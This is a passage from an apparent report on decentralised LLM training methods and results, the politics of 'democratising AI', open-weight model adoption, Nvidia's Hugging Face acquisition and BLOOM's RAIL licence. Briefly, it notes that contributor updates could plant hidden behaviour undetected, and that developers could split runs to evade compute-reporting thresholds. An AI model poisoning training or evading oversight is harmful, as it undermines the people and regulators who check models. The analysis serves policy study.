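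Data centres connect their machines with special cabling that carries hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the speed between servers. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections by the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years.

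Ordinary training also needs reliable machines, because one slow or broken GPU holds up all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Spare machines and checkpoints kept BLOOM's run going, but they would not be enough if volunteers left every few minutes.

### The DiLoCo method

At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that participants communicate far less often. Each one trains alone for many steps and then reports only the overall change. Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and k the number of participants. Participant i trains for H steps on its own text and ends with weights θᵢ. The group then updates the shared weights as follows:

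1. Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
2. Δ̄ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k. The group averages these differences.
3. m ← βm + Δ̄. It adds the average to a running total, m, in which older rounds count for less.
4. θ ← θ − α(Δ̄ + βm). It moves the shared weights by the average plus a share of the running total.

α sets the size of the shared step, and β sets how much earlier rounds matter. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two participants end with 0.90 and 0.94. Their values fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. With α = 1 and β = 0, the new shared value is 0.92, halfway between theirs. A positive β pushes the weight further in the direction of recent rounds and improved results in the experiments.

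Douillard and colleagues cut communication by a factor of 500 with eight participants and 500 steps per round. Their 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same time and computing. The largest model they tried had only 400 million parameters, and later experiments were less favourable. Epoch AI calculates from those experiments that going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If the waste keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a central cluster.

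Sending updates less often does not make them smaller. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, added a way to compress them, called SparseLoCo. Each participant sends only the largest values in its update, rounded to a few bits, and keeps the rest in a local store, e:

- eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ adds the new change to what the participant has not yet sent.
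- sᵢ, the message, contains the largest values in eᵢ after rounding.
- eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ removes what the participant has just sent.
- θ ← θ − α × (the average of all sᵢ) updates the shared weights.

SparseLoCo stores small changes, and those that keep pointing in the same direction accumulate until they are large enough to send. This store largely serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's running total, so SparseLoCo drops that total. In a test with a 512-million-parameter model, SparseLoCo ended with a prediction error of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training. Each participant sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, while ordinary training would have required 2.5 terabytes.

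### The bandwidth needed for 72 billion parameters

The largest test of SparseLoCo is Covenant-72B, a model that the company Covenant AI trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that they compressed each update more than 146-fold. The factor follows from their settings. They divided the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position:

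- full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
- ratio: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

So the factor is relative to sending a full update in 32-bit numbers. Many developers send 16-bit numbers, as Sarfi and colleagues did in their own test of ordinary training, and compared with that the factor would be 73. The factor doesn't include the separate saving from communicating only once every 30 steps.

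Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, so a full 32-bit update takes up 291 gigabytes. Compression reduces this to 2.0 gigabytes. The table shows how long one participant would need to upload an update at 110 megabits per second, the limit Lidin and colleagues assume.

| Method | Size of update | Upload time | Computing between uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update after every step | 291 GB | 5.9 hours | 40 seconds |
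| Full update every 30 steps | 291 GB | 5.9 hours | 20 minutes |
| Compressed update every 30 steps | 2.0 GB | 2.4 minutes | 20 minutes |

Neither saving would have been enough alone, and even with both, the reported timings do not seem to match the stated connection speeds. Each participant also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, or 38 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. Yet Lidin and colleagues report that all communication took an average of 70 seconds, which kept the GPUs busy 94.5 per cent of the time. At the stated speeds, the GPUs would have been busy nearer 62 per cent of the time. The numbers would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster, but few homes have connections that fast.

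### From volunteers to open entry

Volunteers have long lent their computers to science. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs. Two BigScience organisers, Thomas Wolf and Yacine Jernite, co-wrote a 2021 paper on training models in a similar way. BigScience also led to Petals, a system for running and fine-tuning BLOOM on volunteers' machines. Each machine held a few of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, so people could use BLOOM without owning enough GPUs to hold it. Petals was not used for pretraining, which is much harder.

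Prime Intellect, a start-up, used contributors' computers to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. The company used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and accepted only contributors it had approved. At most 14 took part at once, with eight GPUs each. In each round, they computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for about eight minutes.

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the scores. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and each computer can do it alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The run used more than 800 machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests suggesting that the resulting model did worse than the one it started from, but cautions that decentralisation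 may not have been the cause. The company trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, dropped the approval step. Anyone with access to a very expensive server could join or leave during the run, since each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 in each round. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than BLOOM.

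Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, works with much cheaper hardware because it divides the model's layers into stages and each computer holds only one. This creates a different communication problem, since every piece of text must pass through all the stages. In Pluralis-8B, the results passed between two stages would fill 671 megabits per text sequence, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues, who trained the model, designed it so that these results always fit a much smaller format, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold. Computers holding the same stage averaged 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, in the background.

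Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090. Pluralis admitted about 60 at a time, and two-thirds of those who tried to join never got in. The company ran the first and last stages on its own computers, and these two stages accounted for 30 per cent of the computing power during the run's most stable period. It also supplied four machines for each of the five stages in between.

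### Results against centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with earlier decentralised models and with two models of similar size trained on central clusters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), on choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU). Random guessing would score about 25%.

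| Model | Where it trained | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 | 1.0 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet, approved contributors | 40 | 1.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open entry | 72 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 Diamond (LLM360) | One cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
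| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | One cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the strongest of the decentralised models and roughly level with the other two. Its lead on MMLU is due in large part to a short final phase of training on better data, much of it instructions with answers. Before that phase it scored 62.5, behind both. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that open entry can produce a competent model, but not that it can produce one that competes with current models.

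The Pluralis run is a better test of how unreliable volunteers affect training, because Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data and compression. They stopped training the reference model less than halfway through. Up to then, its prediction error was only slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B, so machines dropping in and out did little damage to learning. They reduced efficiency more, as the volunteer network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a central cluster training a Llama model of similar size.

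### Checking and paying contributors

An open run attracts people who want the reward without the work, and possibly some who want to damage the model. Covenant AI handled this with a program called Gauntlet, which scores the submitted updates:

1. It checks that each participant is active and has the current version of the model.
2. For a sample of participants, it measures the model's prediction error on a little text before and after applying their update. A useful update lowers the error.
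3. It repeats the test on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant probably copied someone else's work or skipped the assignment, and receives a negative score.
4. It keeps a ranking over time, so one lucky round counts for little, and selects up to 20 updates for the average.

Gauntlet also rescales unusually large updates so that no single participant can dominate. Participants earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain on which people contribute computing power to AI projects. On average 24 participants submitted updates in each round, so about seven had theirs left out. These tests are well suited to catching laziness but weaker against sabotage, since an update could improve predictions on ordinary text and still teach the model some hidden behaviour.

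Pluralis mostly checked machines before they joined. Its admission server tested each machine's memory and connection, and verified that it was running an unmodified copy of the software. Machines that failed two of their last three attempts at averaging shut themselves down. Contributors could see their score and rank on a public dashboard. Pluralis has proposed a more radical design for paying them.

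### Models that no participant can copy

Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and contributors cannot easily earn that back if anyone can download the result for free. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the weights inside the network, where people would pay to use the model and the contributors would share the income.

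Even when the model is split into stages, a patient attacker could leave and rejoin until they had copied every stage. The design therefore keeps changing the stages so that copies from different times do not work together. Suppose one stage multiplies a number by 3 and the next by 4, for a total of 12. The software picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 6 and 2, still 12 in total. Later it picks 5, and they become 30 and 0.4. An attacker who copied the first stage early (6) and the second one late (0.4) gets a total of 2.4 instead of 12.

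Real stages contain matrices instead of single numbers. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the software replaces them with VT and T⁻¹U, where T is a random invertible matrix. The product VT × T⁻¹U equals VU, so the model behaves as before. Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to two small models without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Repairing a mismatched copy by fine-tuning took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. But these models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and the protection assumes that an attacker controls only a small share of the network.

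Avraham and colleagues present their approach as a path to open-source training of leading models, but a model that nobody can download is not open-weight, even if its code and data are public. They write that no single party ever holds all the weights. But in the Pluralis-8B run, the company had machines in every stage and saved checkpoints from them, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

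### Oversight without a host

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on large training runs needing large data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies. Spreading a run over several sites does not by itself prevent regulation. OpenAI used more than one data centre for GPT-4.5, and a government could still ask OpenAI to pause. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about networks that nobody coordinates. If machines can join without approval and the run continues when some drop out, a government has no obvious person to ask and no single place to shut the run down. It may also be unclear who has the legal duties of a provider.

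Distributed training also makes it harder to count the FLOP used to train a model. Some rules apply only above a certain number of FLOP, and a developer could hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Cloud companies might notice the traffic between the parts if they shared information, but INTELLECT-1's contributors synchronised only about once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could make the pattern less regular.

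No run described here has reached that point. Covenant AI's engineers changed the learning rate during training when progress stalled, and their system selected which updates to use. Pluralis could have ended its run by switching off its own machines or refusing to renew the credentials contributors needed. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized". In terms of the four questions about community projects, outsiders supplied many of the computers, but the companies still set the goal and could stop the run.

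Every Covenant-72B participant held a full copy of the model, so others could have continued training from the last round without the company. In an unextractable design, no participant has a full copy, and the model stops working if all the machines holding any one stage go offline. A mature network of this kind might therefore be easier to shut down than an ordinary open-weight model, if the authorities could find those machines.

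Supporters of decentralised training say that it weakens the hold of a few companies over AI. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if the work suited consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues add that hospitals or carmakers might let a model learn from private data that never leaves their own computers. The demand for places in the Pluralis run shows that people with suitable GPUs are willing to lend them, but lending a GPU gave them no say over the training data or the design. Large companies can also adopt any technique that works, and they have far more chips to use it on.

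### How far the method can scale

How much this matters for oversight depends on how large a model such networks can train. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI in December 2025, is that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

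Epoch AI does not expect decentralised networks to catch up this decade. It thinks engineers will overcome the bandwidth problem, but that the networks will not gather enough computers. It estimates that they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on comparisons with Folding@home at its peak and the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The range is plausible. Covenant-72B's batch sizes and timings imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, and Folding@home's peak was about 35 times that, close to the lower end. The upper end is much more speculative, because people bought Bitcoin equipment for profit, and an AI network would have to pay equally well.

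The 2026 runs do not show continued twentyfold growth. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, about 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B used only 3 × 10²² FLOP.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks that controlling AI computing would require unrealistic control over distributed computing in general. For now, distributed training runs are much smaller than the leading ones, so rules aimed at large data centres still cover the most capable models. These rules are much less useful for models the size of Covenant-72B, which a few dozen well-equipped participants can already train over the internet.

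## What democratising AI means, and how far these projects do it

When BigScience released BLOOM, an *MIT Technology Review* headline called it a "radical new project to democratize AI". Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI have used the same word for their own products. Few people who use it explain what they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that use the term and found that 75 per cent gave no goal for democratisation and 59 per cent did not say how it would be achieved. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use, especially for people without expertise.

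### Four meanings of the word

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues separate four things that AI companies mean by the term.

| Meaning | What more people get | Ways to bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI tools they can run | Lower prices, simpler interfaces, better internet access |
| Development | A part in designing and building AI | Shared models, grants of computing time, coordination of volunteers |
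| Profits | A share of what AI companies earn | Philanthropy, taxes, payment for training data |
| Governance | Influence over decisions about the other three | Legislation, stakeholder bodies, citizens' assemblies |

The first three are all forms of access. Governance concerns who decides how much access there should be, and Seger and colleagues think it takes precedence. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from having it, but someone could repurpose it to find new toxins. If the public decided that only licensed laboratories should run the tool but everyone should have the resulting medicines, a developer who gave everyone a copy would widen use but override that decision. Seger and colleagues suggest that people who only mean "make available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation".

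Their ranking is hard to apply. A model released on the internet affects people in every country, and no existing body can decide for all of them. A company that keeps its model private until such a body exists has also decided alone. Seger and colleagues discuss one possible answer, a panel chosen by lot to represent everyone affected, which hears from experts before it decides. Meta has tried this on a nearly global scale. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes milestones for measuring how far an organisation has moved towards such processes. It counts Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped write principles for a chatbot, as an early step. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so a closed company can share some decisions with the public that an open one makes alone.

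### Stable Diffusion: wide use, no public say

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Anyone who accepted the terms could download it, run it on a consumer GPU and change it. This let many more people use the model and take part in development. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, defended open release as the alternative to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

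But Stability AI was itself unelected. The artists whose pictures the model was trained on had no vote on the release, and neither did people who might appear in fake images. As Seger and colleagues point out, Mostaque explained why control should be spread out but did not address who should make such a decision or how.

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, Google researchers developed a technique for teaching an image generator a particular subject or style. They withheld the code because malicious users might use the images to mislead people. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique for Stable Diffusion and published the code. Stability AI's release had let that person override Google's decision on everyone's behalf. Many people now controlled their own copies of the model, but the public still had no way to make such decisions together.

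### Use: millions of models, few of them popular

Open models have done most for the first meaning. Hugging Face's report for autumn 2026 counts more than 3 million public models on its platform, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In Mozilla's developer survey, 79 per cent of respondents used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both, so evidently every respondent used at least one kind. Mozilla also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, and found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic there in August 2026 were open-weight. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, so its traffic probably overstates open models' share of overall AI use.

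The 3 million models offer less choice than it might seem. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. This is close to the often-quoted claim that 1 per cent of models get 99 per cent of downloads, but 1.5 per cent is still about 44,000 repositories with real use.

Estimates of how concentrated downloads are among the top models differ widely. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributes nearly half of all downloads to about 200 models, whereas in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) it took a sample of 2,875 models to cover 49.6 per cent. The second study filtered and normalised the raw download counts first, which may explain much of the difference.

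Downloads are also a poor guide to how many people use a model. If a company's servers download a fresh copy every time they start, they can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters have received 83 per cent of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion only 1 per cent, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). But download counts don't include use through hosted services, which is how people mostly use the largest models.

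Qwen is very likely the most widely used open model family, but the published figures don't show by how much. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* compares Alibaba's own total of 3 billion with Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. It reports that Qwen reached its total in six months, but Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* describes the same 3 billion as cumulative. Alibaba also claims that more than 300,000 models are derived from Qwen, while Hugging Face's autumn report counts just over 170,000.

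Many developers who try open models do not end up relying on them. In Mozilla's survey, 51 per cent of those using open models had put one into a working product, against 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla blames poor tooling, but its respondents most often named the cost of computing (27 per cent), followed by security, privacy and compliance (26 per cent). Only 17 per cent said that the models were not good enough. Developers who get the weights for free still have to pay to run them. On Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the overall leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below.

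### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by two to five months, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, or by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Mozilla. The gap has narrowed quickly. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that, on one scale, the best open models scored 54 in spring 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. By September, Mozilla put the difference at three points.

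It varies a great deal between tasks, as these results from Mozilla's report show. The companies that made the models ran most of the tests themselves.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3: 88.3 | OpenAI's Sol: 88.8 |
| Real software-engineering problems (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |

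Fable 5 led Kimi K3 on professional knowledge work by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. That lead corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)), or about 63 per cent. But Kimi K3 ranked first at building the visible parts of websites.

Well-funded companies make these models, and most of the companies are Chinese, including Moonshot AI (Kimi K3), Zhipu (GLM-5.3) and Alibaba (Qwen 3.8). Fully open and community models trail much further behind, although the evidence for this is patchier. Comma (2025) and Covenant-72B (2026) only matched Meta's models from 2023. Marin's first model beat a more recent Llama model, but both were small. The larger K2 Horizon is probably closer to the leaders, and a well-financed institute built it.

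Money explains much of this. Mint reports that the American start-up Arcee AI spent roughly $20 million to train its open-weight model Trinity Large, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. That is almost three times the higher estimate of the value of BLOOM's computing grant. Trinity Large still trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many tests.

### Development: who was invited and who contributed

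Seger and colleagues give BigScience as an example of democratic development, because it supplied the coordination that volunteers need as well as the files. It invited people from many countries but a narrow range of occupations, and only about three in ten of those who registered left a traceable contribution. Aya, which needed language skills more than credentials, drew the most contributors, but they joined after Google had pretrained the underlying model.

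For a while, community projects supplied a good part of the models that other developers built with. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) studied which models appear together in Spaces, the small apps that people publish on Hugging Face. EleutherAI had made 15 of the 100 models that most often appeared alongside others, more than Meta, and BigScience had made 9. An app that lets visitors compare dozens of models would raise the count for all of them, so the count measures availability as much as preference. By the following year, when Linåker and colleagues looked for projects to study, community models no longer stood out among the most used.

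Far more people now take part by modifying a finished model. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper citing a South Korean think tank, developers in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. They built 49.3 per cent of these on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American ones and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 per cent. Developers in the United States also depend on Chinese models. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released there in the first seven months of 2026 were modified or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻, which cites Hugging Face's summer figures.

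These developers can switch to another base model, and the Korean figures show how quickly they do, but they still inherit the choices its makers made about data and languages.

Contributing data may be a more promising way for people to take part. IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告：机器人数据集热度跃居第二，仅次于文本生成* (2026) reports that the number of robotics data sets on Hugging Face grew fifteenfold in a year, as thousands of people uploaded recordings from their own robots. But the two most downloaded robotics data sets in the previous month came from a robot manufacturer and Peking University.

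### Who earns from open models

The savings from open models have spread much more widely than the profits. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of web-page design, and its list price is $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Claude. The real saving is often smaller than list prices suggest. The Korean study found that Chinese models cost about a thirty-fourth as much as the top models per unit of output, but about a quarter as much over a full set of tests, perhaps because they produced more text to reach an answer.

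The companies that profit usually sell something alongside the free model. Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud business, and Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open release bring Chinese developers more users, whose adoption helps the developers improve their models and attract still more users.

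Companies that only make open models find it much harder to raise money. Arcee's founders and backers told the *Wall Street Journal* that many investors doubted a free model could earn revenue, and that others feared it would hurt their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies and xAI took nearly two-thirds of the $255.5 billion that AI start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2026.

Democratising profits, as Seger and colleagues use the term, would require companies to share what they earn, and none of this does that. One proposal for doing so, the Windfall Clause, would bind companies that sign it to donate part of any profits above a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1 per cent. BigScience had no profits to share and did not pay its volunteers, but its host has since become very valuable.

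### What an outsider could decide

People who download BLOOM or Kimi K3 control their own copies. They can fine-tune the model and run it on private data, and the developer cannot withdraw it or raise its price. This matters to a hospital or a government that does not want to depend on a foreign supplier.

It is different from having a say in the model that everyone else uses. No community project's host gave outsiders a binding vote on release, and most hosts also chose the goal themselves. A vote would have helped less than it seems, because Seger and colleagues warn that self-selected participants have only a weak claim to speak for the public. A few hundred researchers who volunteer because they want open models to exist are unrepresentative of the people those models affect.

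Sometimes a community gains control by being less open. Mozilla's report begins with a Māori-language broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. If a language belongs to its speakers, this is more democratic than uploading the recordings for everyone. BigScience's unfinished network of data custodians relied on the same idea.

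### The case that open AI still depends on a few firms

Control over a copy of a model is of little use without a computer to run it on. This point is central to *Open (for Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts, they argue that people wrongly apply the promises of open-source software to AI. A programmer can write useful software on a laptop and give it away, but AI requires specialised and costly resources that a few large technology companies hold. Opening a model leaves those companies in control of the chips, data and platforms that everyone else needs, and can bring them more customers.

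The argument is strongest for chips. BigScience, BigCode, Covenant AI and Pluralis all trained on Nvidia's GPUs, and Marin's main alternative to them came from Google. Even the runs designed to avoid large data centres needed Nvidia hardware. The Indian Express (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than half. Developers also write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which makes switching to other chips harder. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that the French competition authority has raised concerns about this dependence.

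It is weaker for data. Volunteers and non-profits assembled ROOTS, The Pile and the Common Pile, and Common Crawl's archive is open to anyone, but large companies have private user data that no community project can match.

Defenders of open models reply that they lower prices, allow outside scrutiny and serve languages that companies neglect. The evidence that they lower prices is good. Mint reports that American companies, including OpenAI, recently cut the price of some high-end models to compete. Open release also limits later price increases. DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 for output, but anyone who has a model's weights can host it more cheaply if the licence permits. But this benefit comes almost entirely from companies' open-weight models, because community models are too weak to push OpenAI to cut prices.

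Outsiders need a model's training data as well as its weights to scrutinise it fully. They found the pirated books in The Pile because they could search it. The most prominent open models are released without their training data, so the models that outsiders can inspect most thoroughly are mostly ones that few people use.

These projects have a mixed record on languages. BLOOM was trained on very little text in most African languages, and its Yoruba translations were useless. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that English is listed for over 75 per cent of the Hugging Face models with any stated language, though these models may support other languages too. Open weights also let local developers add languages, as GoTo did with Javanese and Sundanese.

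The critics and the defenders are largely answering different questions. Cheaper models and better performance in Javanese help democratise the use and development of AI. Widder, Whittaker and West ask who has power over the industry, and one company can lose control over prices while another gains more control over chips.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the host of BigScience and the main platform for open models, for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and continue to support competing clouds and chips. He also promised that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or distribute models through it. He wrote that Hugging Face's head had approached Nvidia about the sale.

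The promise to host everyone's models is believable because Nvidia benefits when more models in use increase demand for chips. Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform. It has also invested in several makers of open-weight models, including Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. In December it announced Nemotron 4 Super, an open-weight model due in 2027 that it is developing with a coalition including Mistral and Nous Research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* notes that success would keep Nvidia's chips and CUDA at the centre of the field.

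Nvidia would, however, gain by breaking its promise of neutrality between chips. It could do so without banning anything. Critics quoted by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could arrange for models on the platform to run fastest on its own hardware. Rival chipmakers use Hugging Face to test and promote their products, and may now hesitate to rely on it. In his post, Huang does not say how long the promises will last or who outside Nvidia could enforce them.

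The US Department of Justice has been asking about the deal as part of a longer investigation of Nvidia. Officials wanted to know whether it would give the company control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. The Indian Express expected European regulators to be harder to satisfy.

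The sale has not closed, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang, who made the promises in a blog post, has since briefly lost his job, and a different chief executive might have felt less bound by them. Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November.

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that about $11.9 billion of the price will go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia. Together, these make up nearly all of the price. The people who uploaded 3 million models and built BLOOM and StarCoder without pay receive no share and had no vote on the sale, though they have had free hosting for years.

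The projects can still take their work elsewhere. BLOOM's weights are on computers around the world, and any other site could host them. Moving Hugging Face's 18 million users, with the tools and habits that connect them, would be far harder. Nvidia's purchase of the company will also transfer some responsibilities. For example, Hugging Face now runs The Stack alone, so once the sale closes, programmers who want to withdraw their code from it will be asking a company that Nvidia owns.

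## Licences that forbid harmful uses

The makers of an open-weight model cannot take back downloaded copies, but they can attach conditions to their use. BigScience released BLOOM under a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use and change a model for free but forbids a list of harmful uses. The main family of such licences is called RAIL (Responsible AI Licences). Developers have applied them to tens of thousands of models, but there is little sign that anyone enforces them.

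### What BLOOM's licence allows and forbids

The *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, reproduced in full by ScanCode LicenseDB, is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". It gives everyone a free, permanent and worldwide right to copy, change, distribute and sell the model. In return, users accept 13 restrictions, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Restrictions | Forbidden uses |
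|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | 1 | Anything that violates an applicable law |
| Harming people | 4 | Exploiting minors; using personal information to harm someone; defamation and harassment; exploiting a vulnerable group |
| Deceiving people | 3 | False information meant to harm others; impersonation; machine-written text without a notice that a machine wrote it |
| Discriminating | 2 | Unfair treatment because of legally protected characteristics, or because of social behaviour or personality |
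| High-stakes decisions and advice | 3 | Fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights; medical advice; policing, justice, immigration and asylum |

BigScience explains in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that it restricted some uses because of the model's technical limits and others for ethical or legal reasons. It drew on its own charter and on the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal.

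The restrictions are meant to apply to everyone who later uses the model. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must include the same list as an enforceable term in their own agreement and provide a copy of the licence, but can otherwise choose their own terms. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it, and offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. A company that fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and sells access to it must therefore bind its customers to the 13 restrictions, and those customers must bind their own users. The GPL uses a similar mechanism to keep software free. The restrictions don't cover the accompanying code, which BigScience released under Apache 2.0.

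### Why its authors turned to licences

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) made the case for such licences before BLOOM existed. Researchers who worried about misuse could publish a model without restrictions or withhold it, as OpenAI initially did with the full version of GPT-2. Ethical guidelines were not binding, and legislation was slow. Developers could use licences immediately and tailor them to a model's known weaknesses. For example, the developers of a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States could forbid its use anywhere else, where a bad forecast might endanger ships or aircraft.

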